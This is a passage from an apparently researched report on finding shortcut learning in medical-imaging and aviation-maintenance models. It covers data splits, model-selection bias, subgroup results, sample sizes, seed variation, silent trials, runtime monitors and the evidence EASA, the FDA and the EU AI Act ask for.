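| Aircraft type | All reports on one type | A temperature pattern peculiar to the familiar engines |
| Airport | All landings at one airport | A car park beside the runway |
| Operator | All reports from one workshop | The workshop code |

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used tissue slide images from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals. The two hospitals' slides differ visibly in colour, and in the study's data colour was also correlated with the presence of cancer. A random split puts both colours in the training and test sets, so a model that relies on colour passes the test. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that traces of how a hospital stains or collects its samples may help a model at the training hospitals and hurt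 it at a new one.

Random splits also separate records that belong together. Suppose every patient has five X-rays and a developer puts a random 20% of the images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The training set therefore contains another X-ray of the same patient for nearly every test image, and the model can score well by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Even with only two X-rays per patient, this would be true of 80% of test images.

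The flight school has the same problem if an aircraft comes back three times with the same broken baffle, or if a teacher model writes several worked answers to one report. It should split its data by aircraft before generating extra answers. Splitting by patient or aircraft stops this leakage but doesn't remove other shortcuts, since a new patient at hospital A still gets hospital A's marks.

### Keeping a final test set

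A developer needs one set of cases for choosing between models and another for the final test. For example, a developer with data from six hospitals could train models on data from four, use the fifth to choose a model, and test that model once on the sixth.

When a developer chooses the model with the highest test score, that score usually overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose 20 versions of the pneumonia model would each be right for 80% of patients at the fifth hospital, and the developer compares them on 200 patients. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would be on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version would appear to be about 85% accurate. The versions would actually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

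Jordan fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation data beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test data. Choosing between runs helped more with the larger version, whose training was less stable.

Choosing which trained model to use can matter as much as the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for coping with new conditions is incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model. They compared nine training methods on seven datasets under three selection rules and found that careful ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) found that model selection is crucial for methods meant to reduce reliance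 on shortcuts, especially when there are more groups and more possible answers.

### When an outside test set shares the shortcut

A test at another hospital exposes the "portable" mark only if the mark is less reliable there. Suppose the developer has several models, each of which follows the mark for some share m of its patients and reads the lungs for the rest. The mark is right for 95% of hospital A's patients, and the lung reading is right 92% of the time everywhere. At a hospital where the mark is right for q per cent of patients:

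accuracy = 92 + (q − 92) × m

| Share of patients for whom the model follows the mark | Hospital A (q = 95) | Hospital C (q = 94) | Hospital B (q = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Half | 93.5% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 95% | 94% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order on data from hospital C as on data from hospital A, so a developer who tested on hospital C's data would feel reassured about the worst of them. The order reverses only on data from hospital B.

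Researchers call the pattern at hospital C "accuracy on the line". Models with higher in-domain accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy out of distribution. Many benchmarks show this pattern, and some researchers have concluded from it that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive the conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the link between the cue and the answer must reverse or become sufficiently noisy outside the training data.

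They then audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified because a model can do well on them while still relying on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, recommends prioritizing benchmarks that don't show this pattern.

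Another outside dataset is of little use if the cue is correlated with the label in the same direction as in the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three groups of images in which the colour of a digit was correlated with its label at +90%, +80% and −90%. The standard methods scored well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding a fourth group at +70% left the worst score far below the median, while adding one at −80% instead brought the two much closer together.

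Relying on a cue does no harm if the cue works at every hospital where anyone will ever use the model, and accuracy on the line is then good news. But a developer rarely knows that a cue will keep working. For example, the mark would lose its predictive value if hospital A began X-raying every patient in bed during an epidemic. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for such natural interventions, and give a pandemic as an example.

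If the pattern is absent, that doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either. Models may rank differently on an outside hospital's X-rays because that hospital labels them differently, which is one explanation for ChexReason's results on the NIH images.

Before paying for an outside test, a hospital should count how often any suspected cue agrees with the diagnosis in the new data. If they agree about as often as in the hospital's own data, it can select cases so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) changed a correlation between training and test data to test methods of interpreting models. In the 400 training examples, one feature always matched the label, while a second appeared in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones, a correlation of −0.8. In the test set, the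 second feature's correlation with the label was about +0.6.

### What a pooled score can hide

A model that relies on a shortcut can have a good average score even at a hospital where the shortcut fails for most patients. Suppose two models check for collapsed lungs, and model X relies on chest drains.

| Patients | Model X, correct | Model Y, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 without a drain | 600 (80%) | 630 (84%) |
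| 250 with a drain | 240 (96%) | 150 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 780 (78%) |

Model X wins overall but is the worse model for three quarters of the patients, including all those whom nobody has treated yet.

Salaudeen later worked with a group at MIT that searched for similar reversals in existing test sets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 image models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed anything abnormal. They tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Across models, in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.85.

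A program called OODSelect then searched the new images for a subset of a given size in which this correlation was as low as possible. It used 60% of the models for the search and 20% for tuning, and the researchers measured the result on the remaining 20%. They repeated this on other datasets, with up to 4,200 models each. For each of five test sets, the table gives the largest subset they tried with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

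| Test set | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Subset's share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | −0.46 | 77% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 27% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 41% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 47% |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | −0.30 | 6% |

The subsets are not just the hard cases. When the researchers picked the X-rays that models most often got wrong, the correlation never fell below −0.44. For a subset as large as the one in the table, it was 0.84, the same as for random subsets of that size.

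MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper's measurements don't support a claim that strong. A negative correlation means that models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse on the subset, not that the top model came last. Even that tendency is doubtful for two of the test sets, because the correlation between the models' ranks, which outliers affect less, was +0.28 for the hospital 5 subset and +0.35 for the sketches. The chest X-ray result is better supported, with a rank correlation of −0.87 in a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 images.

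The search also chose images based on which models got them right, so a subset need not be a group that a doctor would recognise. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the reversals on new models but not on new images. Some features, including pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) and support devices, differed significantly in frequency between the X-ray subset and the full set, but nobody removed devices from the images to see whether the models' answers changed. The experiment is good evidence that a pooled score can hide a reversed ranking, but weaker evidence that any particular shortcut caused the reversal.

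None of these were reasoning models. The MIT group also tested general vision-language models without further training and found positive correlations in every case, including 0.94 on chest X-rays. They caution against treating this as evidence of robustness, because those models may have been trained on both sets of images or on neither.

A hospital cannot train 1,800 models, but it can decide on the groups before the test. It could report results by X-ray machine, by ward, and by whether the patient had a drain, and give the number of cases beside each score.

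### How many cases each group needs

A group's score means little if it rests on ten patients. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether accuracy falls from 92% on ordinary cases to 70% on conflict cases. The usual standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

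n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.21) / 0.0484, or about 46.

If conflict cases make up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 920 patients to contain 46 of them. Because such a sample has far more than 46 ordinary cases for comparison, about 35 conflict cases are enough, but finding those still takes about 700 patients. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 92% versus 85%, takes about 320 cases per group, or 6,400 patients in a random sample.

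It usually takes less work to search the records for conflict cases. The hospital needs to look for both kinds, unmarked patients with pneumonia and marked patients without it, since a model may handle one group well and the other badly. It should not report the average accuracy on this enriched test set as the model's expected accuracy, because conflict cases are much rarer among the patients it usually sees.

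A perfect score has limits too. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. No errors in 300 cases therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1%. No errors in 46 conflict cases leaves room for a failure rate of about 6%.

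### Why many patients can still count as one hospital

The rule requires independent cases. Ten thousand patients at one hospital share its machines, staff and habits, so they provide a lot of information about that hospital but little about others.

Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points and averages about 80%. If a developer tests it on m patients at each of k hospitals, the uncertainty in its estimate of average accuracy across hospitals is roughly

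√(8²/k + 40²/(k × m)) points

where 40 is the standard deviation, in points, of a single right-or-wrong answer. With 100 patients at one hospital, this comes to 8.9 points. With 10,000 patients there, it is still 8.0. With 100 patients at each of ten hospitals, it falls to 2.8.

The same logic applies to estimating the share of hospitals where a model would fail. If the model passes at one hospital chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on that share is 95%, so the test provides almost no information. Passing at five randomly chosen hospitals lowers the bound to 45%, and passing at 29 brings it below 10%. All 71,433 of the MIT group's outside X-rays came from one institution. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends using several test domains for this kind of evaluation.

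In aviation, a common target for the most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years, and would have to start again after any change to the model. Simulation can be faster, but it tests only the conditions that someone has built into the simulator.

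Engineers therefore have to rely partly on the design, for instance by adding a second system to catch the first one's errors. About 300,000 failure-free hours of testing would support a failure rate of once in 100,000 hours for each system. If both systems had that rate and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But two models trained on the same fault reports may have learned the same workshop code, in which case their failures would not be independent.

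### Comparing several training runs

Training the same model several times can reveal a shortcut that only some of the runs learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI's sentence pairs, changing only the random seed. In-domain accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested for a shortcut suggested by the training data, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on word overlap would predict that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the runs.

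Repeated runs also help avoid crediting a training method with a lucky result. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical image models whose scores had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. With fewer than 300 test cases, a model with a 6-point lead still had more than a 5% chance of being the worse one. More test cases don't remove the variation between seeds, which alone gives the difference between two methods a standard deviation of 1.4 points if each is run once. A 1-point lead then has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong, however large the test set is. The 1-point standard deviation comes from studies with at most 188 test cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger sets.

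In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, by Jain and Linares (2026), a language model proposes changes to the script that trains spacecraft controllers. The system credits an improvement only if it exceeds the measured variation between seeds by a fixed margin and does so again with new seeds. This screens out improvements due to chance but does not detect a shortcut that works in the simulator every time.

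Disagreement between runs is also useful because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. D'Amour and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pairs of runs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of unusual photographs of the same kinds of object. For a network with much more pretraining, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%.

The flight school could fine-tune five copies of its model with different seeds, run them all on several hundred undiagnosed reports from a new workshop, and have a mechanic check the reports on which the copies disagree. Running one copy five times on each report is not a substitute, because that copy has the same shortcuts every time.

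How much the models disagree is a poor guide to the model's accuracy at the new workshop. *ODP Bench* (2025) tested methods of predicting accuracy on unlabeled new data, including agreement between models. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes.

Checking only the examples on which runs disagree also misses every error that all the runs share. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models were all right on 6,526 of the 9,815 in-domain examples and all wrong on 526, though some of those 526 probably have wrong labels. A typical run made about 1,570 errors, so a reviewer who checked only the disputed examples would have missed about a third of them. Combining the runs' answers would not have corrected those errors either. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that combining models helps when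 a misleading cue points weakly towards several answers, but the "portable" mark points to only one.

Since every copy may have learned the same shortcut, the reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases on which the copies agree. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the error rate across all such cases is probably below 5%. The developer could also vary more than the seed by leaving a different hospital out of each copy's training data, or add an untuned general model to the comparison.

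## From test results to a decision to deploy

A developer can use test results to settle whether to use a model only if they have decided beforehand which results would rule it out. Otherwise, they can easily treat a bad score from a new workshop as a reason to lower the pass mark. The steps below go roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Stopping may mean repairing the model, giving it a narrower job or abandoning it.

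| Step | What the developer does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | States the operational design domain (the intended conditions of use) | Staff could not tell, before using the model, whether a case falls inside it |
| 2. Shortcuts | Lists plausible shortcuts with people who do the work | Nobody can find or make cases in which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| 3. Thresholds | Writes down the lowest acceptable score for each important group | There are too few cases to tell a good model from a bad one |
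| 4. Baseline | Runs the untuned model on development cases from elsewhere | The specialised model is no better |
| 5. Final tests | Tests the model on new sites, conflict cases, edited cases and questions outside its field | The model misses any threshold |
| 6. Silent trial | Runs the model on live cases without letting its output affect decisions | The model misses a threshold, or live cases differ from the stated domain |

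### A model that sorts chest X-rays

Suppose hospital A wants its pneumonia model to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first. If the model wrongly reports no pneumonia, a sick patient could wait hours for a radiologist to read the X-ray, but would not be sent home on the model's result alone.

The hospital limits the model to adults with a referral note and a frontal image from one of its own machines. Staff can check these conditions before the model runs, and patients who don't meet them join the ordinary queue. A limit such as "no unusual lung disease" would be useless, because nobody knows whether a patient meets it until someone has read the image.

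Radiographers should help list the shortcuts, since they know which patients have their X-rays in bed and why. Besides the "portable" mark, they might name chest drains, heart-monitor wires and the ward on the referral note. The doctor may also have written on the note that they suspect pneumonia. That suspicion is real evidence, but a model that relies mostly on it won't help patients with pneumonia whose doctors don't suspect it.

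The most important threshold is for patients who have pneumonia but no mark. The hospital could collect 100 of them from other hospitals and require the model to catch at least 87. A model that catches 92% of such patients in the long run would pass about 97% of the time, while one that catches 80% would pass about 5% of the time. If the hospital tested only 20 patients and required the model to catch 18, those chances would be 79% and 21%, so it should find more patients before going on. It also needs a limit on false alarms among marked patients without pneumonia, because a model that called every X-ray urgent would catch every case of pneumonia.

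The hospital sets the baseline by running the original model and the best permitted general model on development cases from another hospital. Only a model that beats this baseline goes on to the final tests, where it must meet every threshold regardless of its average score. ChexReason would not have reached the final tests, since it did no better than the original MedGemma on either outside collection.

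### A model that advises mechanics

The flight school cannot define its model's domain by fault, because the mechanic doesn't know the fault at the start. It has to define the domain by what the mechanic does know, such as the aircraft type, the engine model and whether the readings are complete. The adviser should then suggest things to check and never clear an aircraft to fly.

Rare faults need a separate decision. The network that Chen and colleagues trained on Cessna 172 records caught fewer than 40% of the cases in fault categories with fewer than 30 examples. A language model might do better because its training data includes text about engines, but the school would need enough cases of each rare fault to show that it does. Until then, mechanics should assume that the adviser can miss those faults and keep to their ordinary troubleshooting procedure.

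Mechanics and office staff can both suggest shortcuts the model might use. A mechanic may know that one workshop rounds its temperatures, and office staff may know that another files its reports only after the repair, when the wording reveals the fault.

The school should set a threshold for each workshop as well as for each common fault. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues set a similar target in *MLEAP* (2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Software that transcribes air traffic control speech had to get no more than 10% of words wrong, regardless of accent, speaking speed or background noise. They also tested ways of checking whether a dataset covers its operational design domain. None was enough by itself, and all needed expert analysis.

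A fair baseline for the adviser is the untuned model with the aircraft's maintenance manual in its prompt. If the untuned model does as well as the adviser on another workshop's reports, the school does not need the adviser, which might have learned the codes used by the school's own workshops.

### Why a repaired model needs new test cases

Suppose the pneumonia model catches only 70 of the 100 unmarked patients. The developer studies the 30 misses, adds similar images to the training data and tests again on the same 100. The new score will probably be higher, but the developer chose the added images to suit those patients. If the 30 images themselves went into training, the model may have memorised them.

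Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, just as choosing the best of 20 versions does. If a developer tested ten versions that each really caught 80% of such patients, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed the 87-out-of-100 test would be about 38%, compared with 5% for a single version.

The new cases must cover more than the fault the developer repaired. A version of TaxiNet retrained with extra images of the runway crossing kept the aircraft on the runway there, but it did worse elsewhere than the other retrained versions.

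A hospital that expects to need several attempts can divide its conflict cases into batches before it starts and open one batch per attempt. A separate team can hold the unopened batches, as one did at Xwing. When the batches run out, the hospital has to collect cases from more patients or stop.

### What a silent trial adds

In a silent trial, the model processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. This tests the model on live data, which are usually less tidy than stored test data. For example, referral notes can arrive late, and a software update can change an image's format. The trial also shows how many cases fall outside the stated domain and how many alerts staff would have to handle.

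Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Because those patients were new, the recovery is much better evidence than a retest on the first set would have been.

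The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a model that spread before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and is not a language model. Epic is an American company whose software holds the records of many hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

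Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

These figures alone do not reveal a shortcut. A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model performed near chance when scored only on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. This suggests that the model depended heavily on signs that doctors were already worried. A silent trial should therefore record when the model makes each prediction and score only those made early enough to be useful.

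A silent trial also measures accuracy before the model can change the outcomes it predicts. Once doctors act on its alerts, a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop the predicted sepsis, so a useful alert can look like a false alarm.

Someone still has to establish the right answers, because the flight school's log records what a mechanic repaired, which may not have been the original fault. An expert who hasn't seen the adviser's answers should check the cases where the adviser and the log disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. The hospital also needs a rule for when the silent model detects a dangerous condition that the staff have missed. A reviewer outside the treating team could look at such cases promptly and warn the doctors if necessary, provided the trial records each warning.

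Rare cases limit what the trial can show. If hospital A takes 40 suitable X-rays a day, it will see about 46 conflict cases in 23 days. It should still run the trial for longer to include other seasons. If the flight school sees 12 broken baffles a year, it would need more than eight years to collect 100. It could share the trial with other schools, or use the adviser only where a mechanic checks for every common fault anyway.

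### When people can see the answers

A silent trial cannot show how people will react to the model. Doctors may accept a wrong answer, ignore a right one or stop looking at alerts because there are too many.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health, shows how much clinicians' reactions to a model's warnings matter. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. GPT-4o, a general model that answers without a reasoning trace, checked clinicians' notes and gave a red warning when it detected a serious problem. Half the clinicians saw the warnings, while for the others the system ran in the background, much as in a silent trial.

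At first, about 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians saw the warnings. After the clinics coached their staff and encouraged them to use the tool, the share fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed near 40% among the others. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with warnings. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

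In a silent trial alone, the warnings would have looked the same before and after the coaching. After a successful silent trial, a hospital should therefore give the model to a few radiologists first and compare their work with that of colleagues who don't have it. It should look especially at cases where the model is wrong, to see whether the radiologists correct its errors or repeat them.

### Monitors that can overrule the model

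A runtime monitor checks each case while the model is in use and can withhold its answer. The simplest monitor enforces the stated domain, for example by sending a child's X-ray straight to the ordinary queue. Another kind measures how unusual a case is. If h is the list of the model's activations for the case, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the training cases, one common measure is:

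distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The monitor refers a case to a person when the distance exceeds a set limit. Suppose that, at this limit, it refers 5% of familiar X-rays and 80% of those from an unfamiliar machine. Out of 1,000 X-rays, including 50 from the unfamiliar machine, it would refer about 88 and miss 10 of the 50.

This kind of monitor can easily miss a shortcut. A patient with pneumonia who walks into hospital A's X-ray room has a cloudy lung and an unmarked image, neither of which is unusual. If somebody already suspects that the model relies on the mark, the hospital could run the model on every X-ray twice, with the mark added and with it erased, and hand over the case if the answers differ. This would help if the mark misleads the model only occasionally, but if the model always follows the mark, the hospital would have to hand over every case.

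Another option is to hand over cases in which the model reports low confidence, but a model that has learned to rely on the mark may be very confident when it is wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 benchmark by Basora and colleagues showed that methods for estimating uncertainty can be dangerously overconfident on unfamiliar aviation data. The benchmark covered neural networks that predict when equipment will fail, so the problem may be larger or smaller in reasoning models. The flight school should test any confidence limit on reports from workshops that were not in the training data.

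When a monitor withholds an answer, something else has to take over, such as the ordinary queue for the X-rays or the usual troubleshooting chart for the mechanics. In a few problems, a simpler system can cover every mistake the model makes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) demonstrated this for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

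The system's advice comes from a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions, speeds and other values. The full table is too large for current flight computers, so the researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. They then ran the networks on every entry in the simplified tables and stored the ones the networks got wrong. In use, the system first checks this list of exceptions, and uses a network only if the situation isn't there.

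The networks reproduced 99.65% of the entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. The vertical version had about 810,000 exceptions among 36.5 million entries, and they took up more than 99% of its 223 mebibytes. Both versions fit on current hardware and always match the tables. Even if a network had learned a shortcut, the list of exceptions would correct every wrong answer it caused.

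The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and the system rounds any other situation to the nearest one on the list. The horizontal version also assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method and expect a full system to be much larger. The method needs a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for chest X-rays or pilots' complaints.

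### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA has no finished rules for a model like the maintenance adviser. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 from November 2025, sets general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace, and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. A 2024 EASA concept paper puts large language models in the hybrid category, so a fine-tuned reasoning model falls outside the proposal no matter how its developer trained it.

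EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet issued that proposal or responded to comments on the first one as of 10 September. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, but this is guidance and not a rule.

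The industry's own standard also has a narrow scope. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft that limited the first issue to supervised models that do not keep learning in use, and that excluded aviation's two most critical assurance levels.

EASA is clearer about the kind of evidence it wants. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking what a system should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal and edge cases, and how its operator will detect declining performance. Applicants may still find it hard to state the operational design domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues found too little guidance on how to do this, so they proposed a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

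The same EASA paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This could apply to the maintenance adviser, but only if the mechanic's check is complete. A mechanic who inspects the baffle that the adviser named can confirm that it is broken. But if the mechanic skips the spark plugs because the adviser didn't mention them, the school is relying on the adviser alone for the conclusion that the plugs are sound.

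### What medical regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images to help diagnose disease counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate the X-ray model if a company sold it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends test data that are independent of the training data, separate results for relevant groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring the device in use. Under separate guidance on predetermined change control plans, a company can seek approval for future updates in advance if it specifies how it will test them. Such a plan would be a good place to commit to testing every repaired version on new conflict cases.

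The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk and requires their developers to manage risks, use suitable data and test against thresholds set in advance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026. It covers how organisations manage quality and does not settle how a developer should test for a shortcut.

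The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices with AI remain under the high-risk rules after the amendment. The August 2028 date would therefore normally apply to the X-ray model. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, so a hospital that uses the model in its emergency department may have to plan for December 2027. For civil aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

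The table compares the tests with EASA's proposed approach, the FDA's recommendations and the AI Act's duties.

| Test or safeguard | EASA | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions of use | Expected | Expected | Required |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Expected level of performance | Performance goals expected | Required |
| Cases from new sites | Evidence of generalisation expected | Independent, representative data recommended | Data must suit the intended setting |
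| Results for separate groups | Representative data expected | Recommended | Checks for harmful bias required |
| Conflict cases and edited inputs | Could support evidence of robustness | Could support evidence of performance | Could support evidence of robustness |
| Questions outside the model's field | Could show unintended behaviour | Could support the risk assessment | Could reveal risks from foreseeable misuse |
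| Silent trial | Not required by name | Not required by name | Not required by name |
| Monitoring after deployment | Expected | Recommended | Required |

None of the three specifically requires conflict cases, so a company could submit good results from several hospitals where the "portable" mark happened to be reliable. A hospital buying the model should ask the company how many unmarked patients with pneumonia it tested the model on and what the results were.
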